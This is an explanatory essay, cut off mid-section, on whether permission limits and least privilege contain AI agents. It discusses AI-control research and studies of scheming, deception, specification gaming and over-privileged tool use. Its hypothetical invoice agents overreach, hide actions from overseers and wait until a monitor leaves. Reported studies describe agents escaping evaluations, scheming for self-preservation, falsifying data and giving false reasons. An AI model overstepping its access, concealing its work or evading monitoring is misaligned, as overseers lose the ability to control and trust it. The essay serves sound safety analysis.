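# Do permission limits stop resourceful AI agents but not adversarial ones?

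## Permissions, least privilege and the disagreement about them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little human help. For example, an agent can open an invoice, compare it with the bank record and send the payment, whereas a chatbot can explain how to pay it. Agents also write and run code, browse the web, handle email and pass parts of a job to other agents, so their errors have effects well beyond a conversation. The usual precaution, which comes from computer security, is to give the agent only the access its task needs and have separate software refuse the rest.

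The value of permission limits became a public dispute in 2026, after a series of incidents in which agents under test escaped the environments meant to contain them. The Indian Express article *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* described an older disagreement behind the dispute. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue what its developers intend, while others work on controlling and securing it from outside. Permission limits belong to the second approach. One claim, a compromise of sorts, is that they stop an agent that merely looks for shortcuts but not one that sets out to defeat them.

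### How an agent acts, and where software can refuse

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses it to mean a system that carries out goal-directed tasks for a user with outside tools. That covers both a simple assistant with a calendar and a large group of agents that split up a job among themselves.

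An agent's language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads that text and looks for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file. When it finds one, it runs the matching tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. This loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. A tool is any program the harness can run this way, such as a file reader, a web browser or a payment service. Many tools connect to other systems that check who is calling. To use them, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to the other system and gives the agent whatever access that identity has.

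Ordinary software always sits between the model's request and any effect in the world, and that software can block the request. A permission boundary is the set of actions and resources that a system outside the model allows an agent, together with the mechanism that enforces it. For example, the harness can check each tool call against a list of allowed calls before running it. The operating system can control which files the agent's programs may read or change, and a network filter can control which addresses, if any, the agent may reach.

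Developers usually combine permission limits. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) collected examples in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for instance, starts with network access off and can edit files only in the folder it is working on. A container (a sealed-off software environment) enforces these limits in the cloud, and the operating system enforces them on a user's own machine. Anthropic argues that agents need both file and network limits, because a hijacked agent with unrestricted access to either files or the network could use it to get around the limits on the other.

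An instruction such as "Leave the payroll files alone", typed into the agent's prompt, is a request to the model. Whether the model complies depends on its training and on everything else in the text it has read. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, which work most of the time, from deterministic ones, which give the same answer however the text given to the model changes. A file permission is deterministic, but it can still be the wrong permission, and the software will enforce it anyway. A gap is a point where the enforced boundary allows more than its designers intended.

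### Least privilege in 1975

Most permission limits are based on least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for controlling what each user can access that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when many people often shared one large computer. They give the military practice of telling people only what they need to know as an example of the same idea.

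Least privilege, they wrote, "primarily" limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact with one another, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They said little here about an intruder who is actively looking for a way around the limits.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper does not clearly make the disputed claim. It is about security, which it defines so strictly that a computer whose features only prevent mistakes has none, even if those features make it likely that any breach was deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder also meant least privilege to work alongside other principles, such as complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object and a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. They thought nobody knew how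 to build a system without flaws, and that even all eight principles would only make the flaws fewer and less serious. It is also hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the proof has to show that every threat was anticipated.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may well be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through all of them in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that the work factor of many mechanisms can't be calculated this way, because no systematic search defeats them. An intruder has to wait for a hardware failure or look for an error in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate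 reliably how long that takes. An AI agent that can read code all night would presumably find such errors sooner, but experiments are needed to measure how much sooner.

### Least privilege for tasks that change

Saltzer and Schroeder noticed early that permissions are easy to describe when they don't change. Their test question was "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. They called such changes a severe complication, especially when running programs request them.

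Agents routinely face this complication. An agent that arranges a business trip needs a calendar, then an airline's website, then a company card. If its owner fixes the permissions at the start, they must cover all three for the whole job, so the agent has access to the card while it is still reading the calendar.

Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that, under least privilege, an agent should have only the capabilities its current task and context require, and that these should change as the task changes. Permissions should attach to the task rather than to the agent's standing identity. When the agent needs more, someone with the authority to do so must grant it explicitly; the agent must not inherit it from a broad grant made at deployment. They also call for credentials that have a defined scope, that expire, and that the agent cannot pass on to anyone else. The agent's developers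 decide which actions are always out of scope, the organisation that deploys it decides when it must ask for permission again, and the cloud provider supplies the isolated environment in which it runs.

Official guidance in Singapore, the United States and China also favors limiting agents' permissions, and China's industry ministry advises against giving agents administrator privileges at all. None of this guidance is binding regulation yet. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory.

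The stated purpose of least privilege has grown since 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder chiefly had accidents and errors in mind, while the 2026 version is meant to limit the impact of "compromised or misbehaving agents". The restatement itself doesn't prove that the same rule can do this.

Temporary permissions, which an agent gets when needed and loses afterwards, are a poor fit for recurring work, so the Frontier Model Forum lists them among the open research questions. If an agent updates a calendar from the inbox every day, its user must either approve the access every day or leave it open. People tend to leave it open, and Huawei Cloud warns users of one popular open-source agent against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

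The other difficulty is who decides what the task now needs. If a person decides, the boundary stays outside the model, but the person has to keep up with the agent. If software decides based on the agent's own account of its next step, the model helps set its own boundary, which defeats much of the purpose of enforcing permissions outside it.

### The locked ledger

Suppose a company tells an agent to reconcile last quarter's supplier invoices, which means matching each one to a payment in the company's three ledgers. The agent has a credential that opens the invoice folder and gives it read-only access to the ledgers. Two of the ledgers open, but the third is locked, and the error message gives no reason. Perhaps someone forgot to add that ledger to the credential, or perhaps the finance director closed it on purpose while auditors go through it.

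The agent cannot finish without the figures in that third ledger, so getting them becomes an instrumental subgoal, which is a goal an agent adopts only because it helps achieve the goal it already has. Nobody asked the agent to open a locked ledger. It has this subgoal only because of the invoices, and would no longer have it if a clerk sent the figures over.

Instrumental subgoals can be harmless, as opening the invoice folder was. The risk comes from how the agent pursues them. It could report the lock and hand in two-thirds of the work. It could ask the finance department for access, which is the explicit authorisation that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. Or it could look for another route to the figures, perhaps through access granted for a different purpose. The Frontier Model Forum describes the general risk that an agent may do damage by trying to fulfil a harmless request in a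 way the user never intended, even without an attacker.

Least privilege would have helped the company modestly, even before the agent reached the lock. The credential is read-only, so a confused agent cannot alter the two ledgers it can open. Whether the boundary also keeps the agent out of the third ledger depends on what else the credential opens and how far the agent searches.

### Two views of what permissions are for

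Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to limit its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect familiar engineering to do much of the limiting, through least privilege, monitoring, fail-safe defaults and reversible actions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they argue that known control methods would have prevented that summer's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face during an evaluation. The essay adds that controlling agents is not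 a solved problem, and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest in it.

The AI-control view comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Its paper *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI developers should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and intentionally tries to subvert them. One can accept this standard without believing that any present model is trying to subvert its safety measures. Redwood Research thinks developers can meet the standard for the first AI systems of transformative usefulness without any fundamental research breakthrough.

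Both camps want safeguards outside the model, and neither thinks good behaviour in training is enough. Both would have a company give the invoice agent a narrow credential. They disagree about how far the company should rely on that credential and what sort of agent it should plan for.

### The claim in two halves

The claim that permission limits stop resourceful agents but not adversarial ones is really two claims:

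- Permission limits contain resourceful agents. A resourceful agent seeks success at its assigned task and may overreach to get it, where overreach is any use of access beyond what the task needs or its instructions allow.
- Permission limits fail against adversarial agents. An adversarial agent aims to defeat the boundary or its overseers for an end they reject, and adapts to their defences.

A boundary contains an agent if the agent causes nothing outside it, or so little and so rarely that the operator can tolerate it. A boundary fails if the operator cannot rely on it, even if it stops some attempts. Both outcomes depend on the boundary and on how capable the agent is, so it is probably not true that all permission limits contain resourceful agents, or that all of them fail against adversarial ones.

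The claim has two halves, that permission limits stop resourceful agents and that they don't stop adversarial ones, and either can be true without the other. Both are true if an agent collecting invoices finds no easy way into a locked ledger and reports the problem, while an adversarial agent keeps looking until it finds a gap. But if the ledger sits on a machine with no connection to the agent's own, there may be no gap that any agent can reach. The limit then stops both agents, and only the first half is true. Or the gap may be so easy to find that the agent collecting invoices goes through it without any malice. An adversarial agent would get through too, so only the second half is true.

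The remaining possibility, though it seems odd, is that permission limits could stop a hostile agent but not a resourceful one. The hostile agent might not try to bypass a limit because a refused attempt would be logged, while a bookkeeping agent focused only on finishing its task might try every route until it found one that worked.

Neither side seems committed to the claim as stated. Narayanan and Kapoor have no reason to accept that a well-built boundary must fail against a hostile agent. Redwood Research cannot think that external safeguards as a whole must fail either, since its own standard requires safeguards that hold. The open question is how much of that protection permissions can provide on their own.

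## What separates a resourceful agent from an adversarial one

Suppose the invoice agent finds a way into the third ledger, copies the figures and leaves that step out of its report to the finance director. The agent sounds resourceful because it was trying to finish the job the company gave it, but it also sounds adversarial because it misled the person responsible for the ledger. The two definitions don't settle the case because they differ in several ways, and an agent can fit one definition in some respects and the other in the rest. Only some of those differences change what an agent does at a permission boundary.

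### Five questions in one contrast

There are five things to ask about an agent that oversteps:

1. Does it know that it is crossing a limit?
2. How long does it search for a way across?
3. Does it conceal what it does, and from whom?
4. Does it have an aim that outlasts the task?
5. Does it behave differently when someone is watching?

Calling an agent "adversarial" suggests that it knows what it is doing, keeps searching, hides from its overseers, wants something beyond the task and waits until nobody is looking. Calling it "merely resourceful" suggests none of this, except perhaps some searching. Real cases rarely fit either description neatly. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class, and the agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation. The user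 had never asked for that, and the agent couldn't undo it. His request is enough to explain what the agent did, without assuming it had any lasting aim or ill will.

Even the question about knowledge can have no clear answer. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company in which personal agents decide, on behalf of four employees, who works on what. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employee refuses to work with a colleague who has a history of harassment, and a third agent keeps pressing them for reasons. Of 140 such agents running on models that anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of those 135 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. In their written reasoning, agents frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim was not false. An invoice agent that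 concludes a locked ledger is probably meant to be open would be just as hard to classify.

It also matters whom the agent is hiding things from. The agents in that experiment were dishonest but loyal to their users: they hid a sensitive complaint from colleagues for the sake of the person who had confided it. An invoice agent that misleads the finance director is hiding its own conduct from someone who is supposed to control it.

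An agent doesn't have to be hostile to spend a long time looking for a way around its limits. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which sets agents tasks that they can't complete by legitimate means, identifies persistence as a central precursor of rule-bending. An agent that keeps going after legitimate methods fail may start looking for a loophole, and the longer it looks, the more likely it is to find one, whatever its motive.

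A lasting aim is the hardest of the five to observe, but it can be tested for. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. The test is to suppose the outcome is guaranteed and ask whether the other policy would then suit the agent equally well. In the invoice case, a clerk would guarantee the outcome by sending the agent the figures. If the agent keeps working on the lock anyway, either it missed the clerk's message or it has an aim other than getting the figures.

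### Five versions of the invoice agent

The mistaken agent has two search tools, one for the invoice folder and one for all finance files. Somebody forgot to exclude the third ledger from the broader tool, and the agent picks that tool because its description mentions payments. The agent finds the missing figures in the results, uses them, and cites the file they came from, without ever learning that the ledger was off limits.

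The knowing agent has tried the third ledger and read the refusal. It also knows from its instructions that a refusal means it should ask the finance department. It still uses the broader tool once, and admits this in its report.

The persistent agent knows all this too, but the broader tool returns nothing useful, so it spends six hours trying other tools and files until it finds the figures. A security analyst who had only the log would probably take it for an intruder, but the agent still reports everything it did, including the attempts that failed.

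The secretive agent does the same but leaves it out of the report. The finance director reads that all the invoices match and assumes somebody unlocked the ledger.

The patient agent also changes what it does depending on who is watching. A colleague in finance reviews its tool calls as they come in, so it works on the two open ledgers while she is there and starts on the third after she goes home in the evening.

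All five have the same aim, which doesn't extend beyond the task, so each of them stops if the clerk sends the figures over in the morning.

The secretive agent is the first that is no longer merely resourceful. The knowing agent already breaks a rule and the persistent agent goes further, but the definition of a resourceful agent allows for overreach. In both cases, the company can read the report, fix the permission and change the instructions. The secretive agent prevents this by concealing what it did from the people overseeing it, whereas the persistent agent only tries to get past the obstacle between it and the figures. The patient agent goes further than the secretive one by adapting to a particular defence.

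Even the patient agent isn't strictly adversarial, though, because an adversarial agent pursues an end that its overseers reject, and the company wants its invoices reconciled. The patient agent would be adversarial if getting figures out of a closed ledger counted as a rejected end, but so would the knowing agent and any other agent that ever knowingly overstepped, and "resourceful" would then describe very little. The secretive and patient agents seem to fall between the two categories. Such intermediate cases also complicate the dispute over how to describe OpenAI's agents of July 2026.

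Any of the five could also have a lasting aim, such as keeping its access to the ledgers after the quarter closes. An agent with that aim might behave worse than the patient agent. Or it might do this quarter's invoices perfectly, ask finance for the missing figures and wait for an answer. In that case, the most worrying difference between the agents would not appear in the log.

### What a permission check has to go on

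A permission check is a function of a few inputs, usually who is asking, what they are asking to do and which resource they are asking for. For the third ledger it comes out as:

allow(invoice credential, read, ledger 3) = no

Some systems also check the time of day or look for a recent approval, but those too are facts about the request. The reason for the request is not an input.

The persistent agent and the secretive agent send identical requests and get identical answers. They differ only in the reports they write afterwards. The patient agent sends its requests at a different hour. An agent that tries 400 files out of diligence gets the same refusals as one that tries the same 400 out of malice. An agent's motive can therefore change how permission limits respond only by changing which requests it sends, how many, in what order and when.

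Requiring the agent to state a purpose with each request wouldn't help much, because the secretive agent would truthfully write "reconciling last quarter's invoices".

People who read the log later can infer more about why an agent acted than the software can, but they still have to guess. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, points out that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions, a misunderstanding or some quirk of the situation, rather than to deliberately act against what people intend.

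Knowing an agent's motive mainly helps an operator predict what the agent will request. It is useful to know which agents have a certain aim if those agents reliably search longer or hide more. Whether language models are that predictable is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly studied as specification gaming and scheming.

### Specification gaming and scheming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, his food turned to gold too. A student who copies someone else's homework to get the mark is also gaming the specification. An agent can meet this definition without knowing about a limit, hiding anything or having an aim beyond the task.

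Specification gaming and overreach overlap less than one might expect. An invoice agent could mark every payment in the third ledger as "matched" without looking at any of them. That would satisfy the wording of the instruction, and permission limits wouldn't prevent it because the agent stays within its permissions. An agent that overreaches by mistake delivers what the company wanted, but does so through access the company didn't mean to give it.

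A related term is reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses for exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation itself, such as the tests meant to check an agent's code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves the term for what models learn to exploit during training. It treats gaming in actual use as something to measure separately, even though reward hacking may often cause it.

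Scheming is a much more demanding term. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual definition, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and breaks it into four claims: that a model may have goals people don't want it to have, pursue them without instruction, use subterfuge because it knows people would object, and know that it is an AI system whose training it could influence. A study of scheming need not assume all four. Of the five questions, the definition covers knowledge and concealment, and usually an aim beyond the task, but not the length of the search.

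The secretive agent therefore fits neither term well. It hides its actions, as a schemer would, but its goal is to finish the invoices, which doesn't seem misaligned.

Measurements of scheming depend heavily on how researchers apply the definition. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, counted a run only if the agent covertly took the misaligned action. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, had a language model look for suggestive evidence of both a misaligned goal and covertness, and that was enough. A run could therefore count as scheming even if the agent wrote down a covert plan but never carried it out.

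### What changes the rate of scheming

Hopman and colleagues split the causes of scheming into agent factors (the model, its standing instructions and its tools) and environmental factors (the stakes for the agent, the oversight it was under and how much its work would influence the outcome). They built four realistic scenarios, each with an opportunity to scheme for self-preservation, for resources or to protect the agent's current goals. In a budget scenario, the agent could misrepresent figures when deleting it was the cheapest option. In another, it could sabotage an evaluation. They ran most conditions 100 times, and the evaluation scenario 50 times.

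When environmental incentives were highest, scheming was close to zero for every model in every scenario, except that Google's Gemini 3 Pro falsified data in 3 of 100 runs of the budget scenario. These results don't rule out occasional scheming, since a model that schemed 1% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without an incident.

The rates changed a lot when Hopman and colleagues added text that encouraged the agent to be more independent and goal-directed. Some of this text came from earlier tests and was adversarial by design, and some came from commercial products. Gemini 3 Pro reacted most strongly:

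| Condition for Gemini 3 Pro | Runs with scheming |
|---|---|
| No added text | 3% |
| Adversarial text from earlier tests | 91% |
| Text from the Comet browser agent | 59% |
| Comet text, without the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Comet text, without any tools | 63% |
| Comet text, replacement instead of deletion at stake | 3% |
| Comet text, agent's analysis only one input among many | 7% |
| Comet text, all three incentives low | 1% |

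Most of the other commercial text barely changed the rates. With the adversarial text, xAI's Grok 4 schemed in all four scenarios, but only in 3% to 20% of runs.

The agent schemed less when it had less to lose and when scheming would achieve less, as one would expect if it were protecting itself. The effect of tools is harder to explain, since removing one tool nearly ended the scheming and removing all of them brought it back. Oddly, telling the agent that the user would later read the spreadsheet raised the scheming rate in some combinations, by up to 25%. The agent's reasoning suggests that mentioning the review drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. Hopman and colleagues conclude that association with words in the prompt drives this behaviour more than coherent strategy does.

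Ruan and colleagues found much higher rates in five older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 400 scenarios, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs even without a long-term goal, pressure or hints. When the prompt assigned a long-term goal, such as staying in service, the rate rose to 74–81% in the four models with reported figures. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

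These figures don't show how often agents scheme in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had already schemed in it. They also compared their automated judge's verdicts with those of human annotators, and reported accuracy and precision of 83.03% each, with 100% recall. Precision is the share of the judge's scheming verdicts that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' scheming cases that the judge caught. These three figures can all be correct only if the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, so the comparison can't show whether it recognises a run without scheming.

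Part of the increase from adding a goal may also be an artefact, because Ruan and colleagues selected their scenarios using prompts that contained a goal and a hint. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem circular analysis. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove one feature, misbehaviour will probably fall whichever feature they remove, and they may wrongly attribute the misbehaviour to that feature. To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

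They then varied 12 features of 11 environments across 23 models and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how to get its way. Examples include a conflict with people's goals and a threat to replace the agent. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant material, should matter less. The researchers measured effects as changes in odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

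Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. In 92% of the cases where stated goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour. Oversight had weak and inconsistent effects. Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything also made little difference. This is evidence against the models calculating consequences, though Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may not have noticed whether the act would achieve anything.

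None of this looks much like the patient agent, which behaves better under observation. Several models in *SchemeArena* behaved slightly worse when the prompt mentioned that someone was monitoring them. The rate for o1, for example, rose from about 71% to 76%.

The results also suggest that "resourceful" and "adversarial" describe a model in a particular set-up better than they describe the model itself. Adding a paragraph about initiative to the prompt could turn the knowing agent into the secretive one, even if the model stays the same. Newer models may be more consistent, but that wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

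### Whether models have motives at all

Summerfield and colleagues object to much of this vocabulary. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in scheming research, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and words such as "pretending" that imply a mind with beliefs and wishes.

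Summerfield and colleagues' main alternative explanation for apparent scheming is that models follow instructions. In several experiments, the researcher gives a model a goal, tells it to pursue that goal at all costs, and then reports that it schemed when it obeyed. Nobody would worry if a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, wavered between the two. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model wavering between finishing its maths problems and shutting down is formally in the same position, and that only the cover story makes it sound alarming. They also compare models to actors. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't revealed a wish to hurt anyone.

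Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a case directly relevant to the invoice agent. Researchers had reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown, and had interpreted this as self-preservation. A later investigation attributed much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task, so what looked adversarial was largely resourceful. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes and why it behaves that way, and they want researchers to claim intent only when they have evidence of why.

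An operator can ask all five questions about the agent's behaviour, without judging what the model believes. Running the task with and without the error message shows whether the agent takes account of the lock. The operator can measure the length of the search by counting attempts or hours, and find omissions by comparing the agent's report with the log. Sending the agent the figures tests whether it has an aim beyond the task, and announcing a review in half of the runs shows whether it behaves differently when watched.

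Some researchers already avoid assuming a motive when they label a model's behavior. Taraz and colleagues define deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief, and leave intent out of their labels. Järviniemi and colleagues write "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned" so as not to imply a motive. Their caution was justified in one environment, where recent Claude models often failed to send an email the user had asked for when their goals conflicted with the user's. The transcripts showed that the models had often asked for clarification first, which doesn't suggest an adversarial motive.

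For Summerfield and colleagues, deception requires that the agent privately keeps an accurate version of what it misreports. Comparing a single report with its log can't distinguish a secretive agent from one that summarises six hours of work badly. Repeated runs would help. If the omitted steps are nearly always ones that finance would object to, poor summarising is no longer a good explanation.

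Mental terms are also hard to avoid entirely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that strategic deception is difficult even to discuss without them, and follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's apparent wish to survive is only moderately useful. It predicts less scheming when the model doesn't face deletion, but it doesn't predict that removing a single file-editing tool would reduce scheming nearly as much.

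The objection that a model may only be playing a part is a good reason not to call it adversarial because of one staged episode. It is a much weaker reason to ignore adversarial behaviour when designing a boundary, because an agent playing a part may still have a working credential, and the permission check will handle its requests like any others.

The behavioural test for the patient agent can fail if the agent recognises the experiment, because it then knows that every run is watched and has no reason to behave differently in any of them. More runs won't fix this. Some of the Claude models that Järviniemi and colleagues studied remarked, unprompted, that they seemed to be in a test.

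## Why a withheld permission binds an agent whatever it wants

An operator who cannot find out what the invoice agent wants can still give it a credential that doesn't cover the third ledger. Every version of the agent gets the same refusal when it requests that ledger, and so would an agent that had meant to steal the company's accounts from the start. The operator can use this limit without deciding whether language models have motives or finding a way to watch the agent secretly.

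### Three premises and a cap

The argument for permission limits has three premises and a conclusion:

- An agent cannot use access that it never got.
- The system that refuses a request does not depend on the model's goodwill.
- The task needs little access, so the operator can grant little.
- The harm the agent can do therefore has a low cap, which is the same for every motive.

Call the set of actions and resources that the boundary allows G. The agent's authority, A(G), is everything it can bring about starting from G, including through other programs and people. For an agent with any motive m:

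harm(m) ≤ the worst outcome in A(G)

The agent's motive appears only on the left side of the inequality. It affects how close the agent comes to the cap, since an agent that wants to do damage will look for the worst outcome, while a careless one will rarely reach it. The inequality is trivially true, so people who disagree about permission limits are disagreeing about how bad the worst outcome in A(G) is.

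The premise about access the agent never got is true by definition if it refers to access that the enforced boundary doesn't allow. If it refers to access that the designers didn't mean to allow, it is true only when the boundary has no gaps. The mistaken invoice agent, for instance, read the third ledger through a gap. The argument also depends on A(G) being not much larger than G, and other programs that act on the agent's behalf can make A(G) much larger.

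The premise that permission limits don't depend on an agent's goodwill fits deterministic controls, such as a file permission or a missing credential, better than some newer permission gates that are themselves AI models. These gates assess each proposed action and make mistakes. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite two tests of the gate in Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions chosen for the test, and outside researchers found a miss rate as high as 81%. Such a gate doesn't depend on the agent's goodwill either, but its decision depends on how an action looks, which the agent can partly control.

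How much access an agent needs depends on the task, but operators could grant much less than they do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a company's analysis in which cloud service accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. But even if operators removed the unused 99%, the remaining 1% could still be dangerous.

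### Limiting power instead of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor make a wider case, in which least privilege is one tool among several. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divides the feared loss of control over AI into two steps. AI systems gain more power over their surroundings as they become more capable, and that power then leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence, they argue, tend to think nobody can stop the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. For example, a company can keep withholding payroll access from an agent as it gets better at accounting.

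Another reason they don't rely on the model's judgement is that the model often lacks context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender is marketing shoes or stealing passwords. To distinguish the two, the model would need extensive personal information about the user, and giving it that information would violate least privilege. They therefore want the main defences downstream of the model, for example in email filters and browser protections. They first make this argument about people who misuse AI, then extend it to AI systems that act against their users' intent. The argument is weaker for those systems, because downstream defences have been tested against human attackers for decades but very little against agents.

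Narayanan and Kapoor also want monitoring, which alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour, and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically at a set threshold, as on stock exchanges when prices fall too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor would also make actions reversible where possible.

The invoice company could use all of these. A circuit breaker might suspend the agent's credential after 20 refusals, and the bank might hold every payment for a day so that someone could cancel it. The breaker would stop the persistent agent early in its six-hour search, but not the mistaken agent, which never gets a refusal. The delay works only for payments, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has read a confidential ledger and sent the figures to someone else.

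The withheld credential and the delayed payment work equally well whatever the agent wants, because neither depends on the agent's behaviour. Monitoring, by contrast, works only if misconduct stands out, and the patient agent waited until its monitor had gone home. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect some AI systems to deceive their overseers, and treat this as an engineering problem.

They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because they think either the person will end up approving everything or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. They seem to be right about the first outcome. Tu and Tu report that users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted about 93% of its permission prompts, although some of those requests were presumably reasonable.

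They think market forces will mainly be what keeps AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. They also expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important decisions. The figures on unused permissions don't fit this very well. Companies have tolerated huge amounts of excess access for years, probably because it does them no harm until something goes wrong.

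### How often agents use more access than they need

Permission limits would matter less if agents used only the privileges they needed without being forced to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios from eight fields, such as healthcare, education and databases. In each scenario, the agent gets one task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools have ordinary privileges, and the other three have more than the task needs.

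In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. An ordinary tool sends the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the stronger tools skips the checks and writes directly to the employee database. Another uses master credentials to update every directory in the company.

The agent has up to five turns. Ordinary tools can return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, because otherwise choosing a stronger one could be sensible.

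Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a stronger tool. It did so immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Most models were also more willing to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to affect more people or records than necessary.

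Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce overreach. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of overreach fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its overreach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests teaches an agent little about which tool to use for a harmless one, such as recording a new manager.

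These agents broke no explicit rule, because they were allowed to use every tool. Their results are good evidence that someone other than the agent should decide how much access it has. If an operator had withheld the stronger tools, no model would have overreached in these scenarios, and every task would still have been possible.

Yang and colleagues never withheld a tool, so their results can't show what an agent does when the stronger tool is missing. It might retry the ordinary tool, give up, or look for access elsewhere. Whether permission limits contain resourceful agents depends on which of these it does. The scenarios were also simulations of at most five turns, which left little time to look for other access.

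### Labels, instructions and training

Agents may choose the stronger tool because nobody tells them how strong it is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, by running all 544 scenarios on eight models. In one condition, they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they instructed the agent to use the minimum permissions and to retry before escalating. Other agents got both the labels and the instruction, or neither. In a control condition, labels in the same format gave each tool's typical response time instead.

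The first call to each ordinary tool always failed, but a second call to it would have worked. The stronger tools worked the first time.

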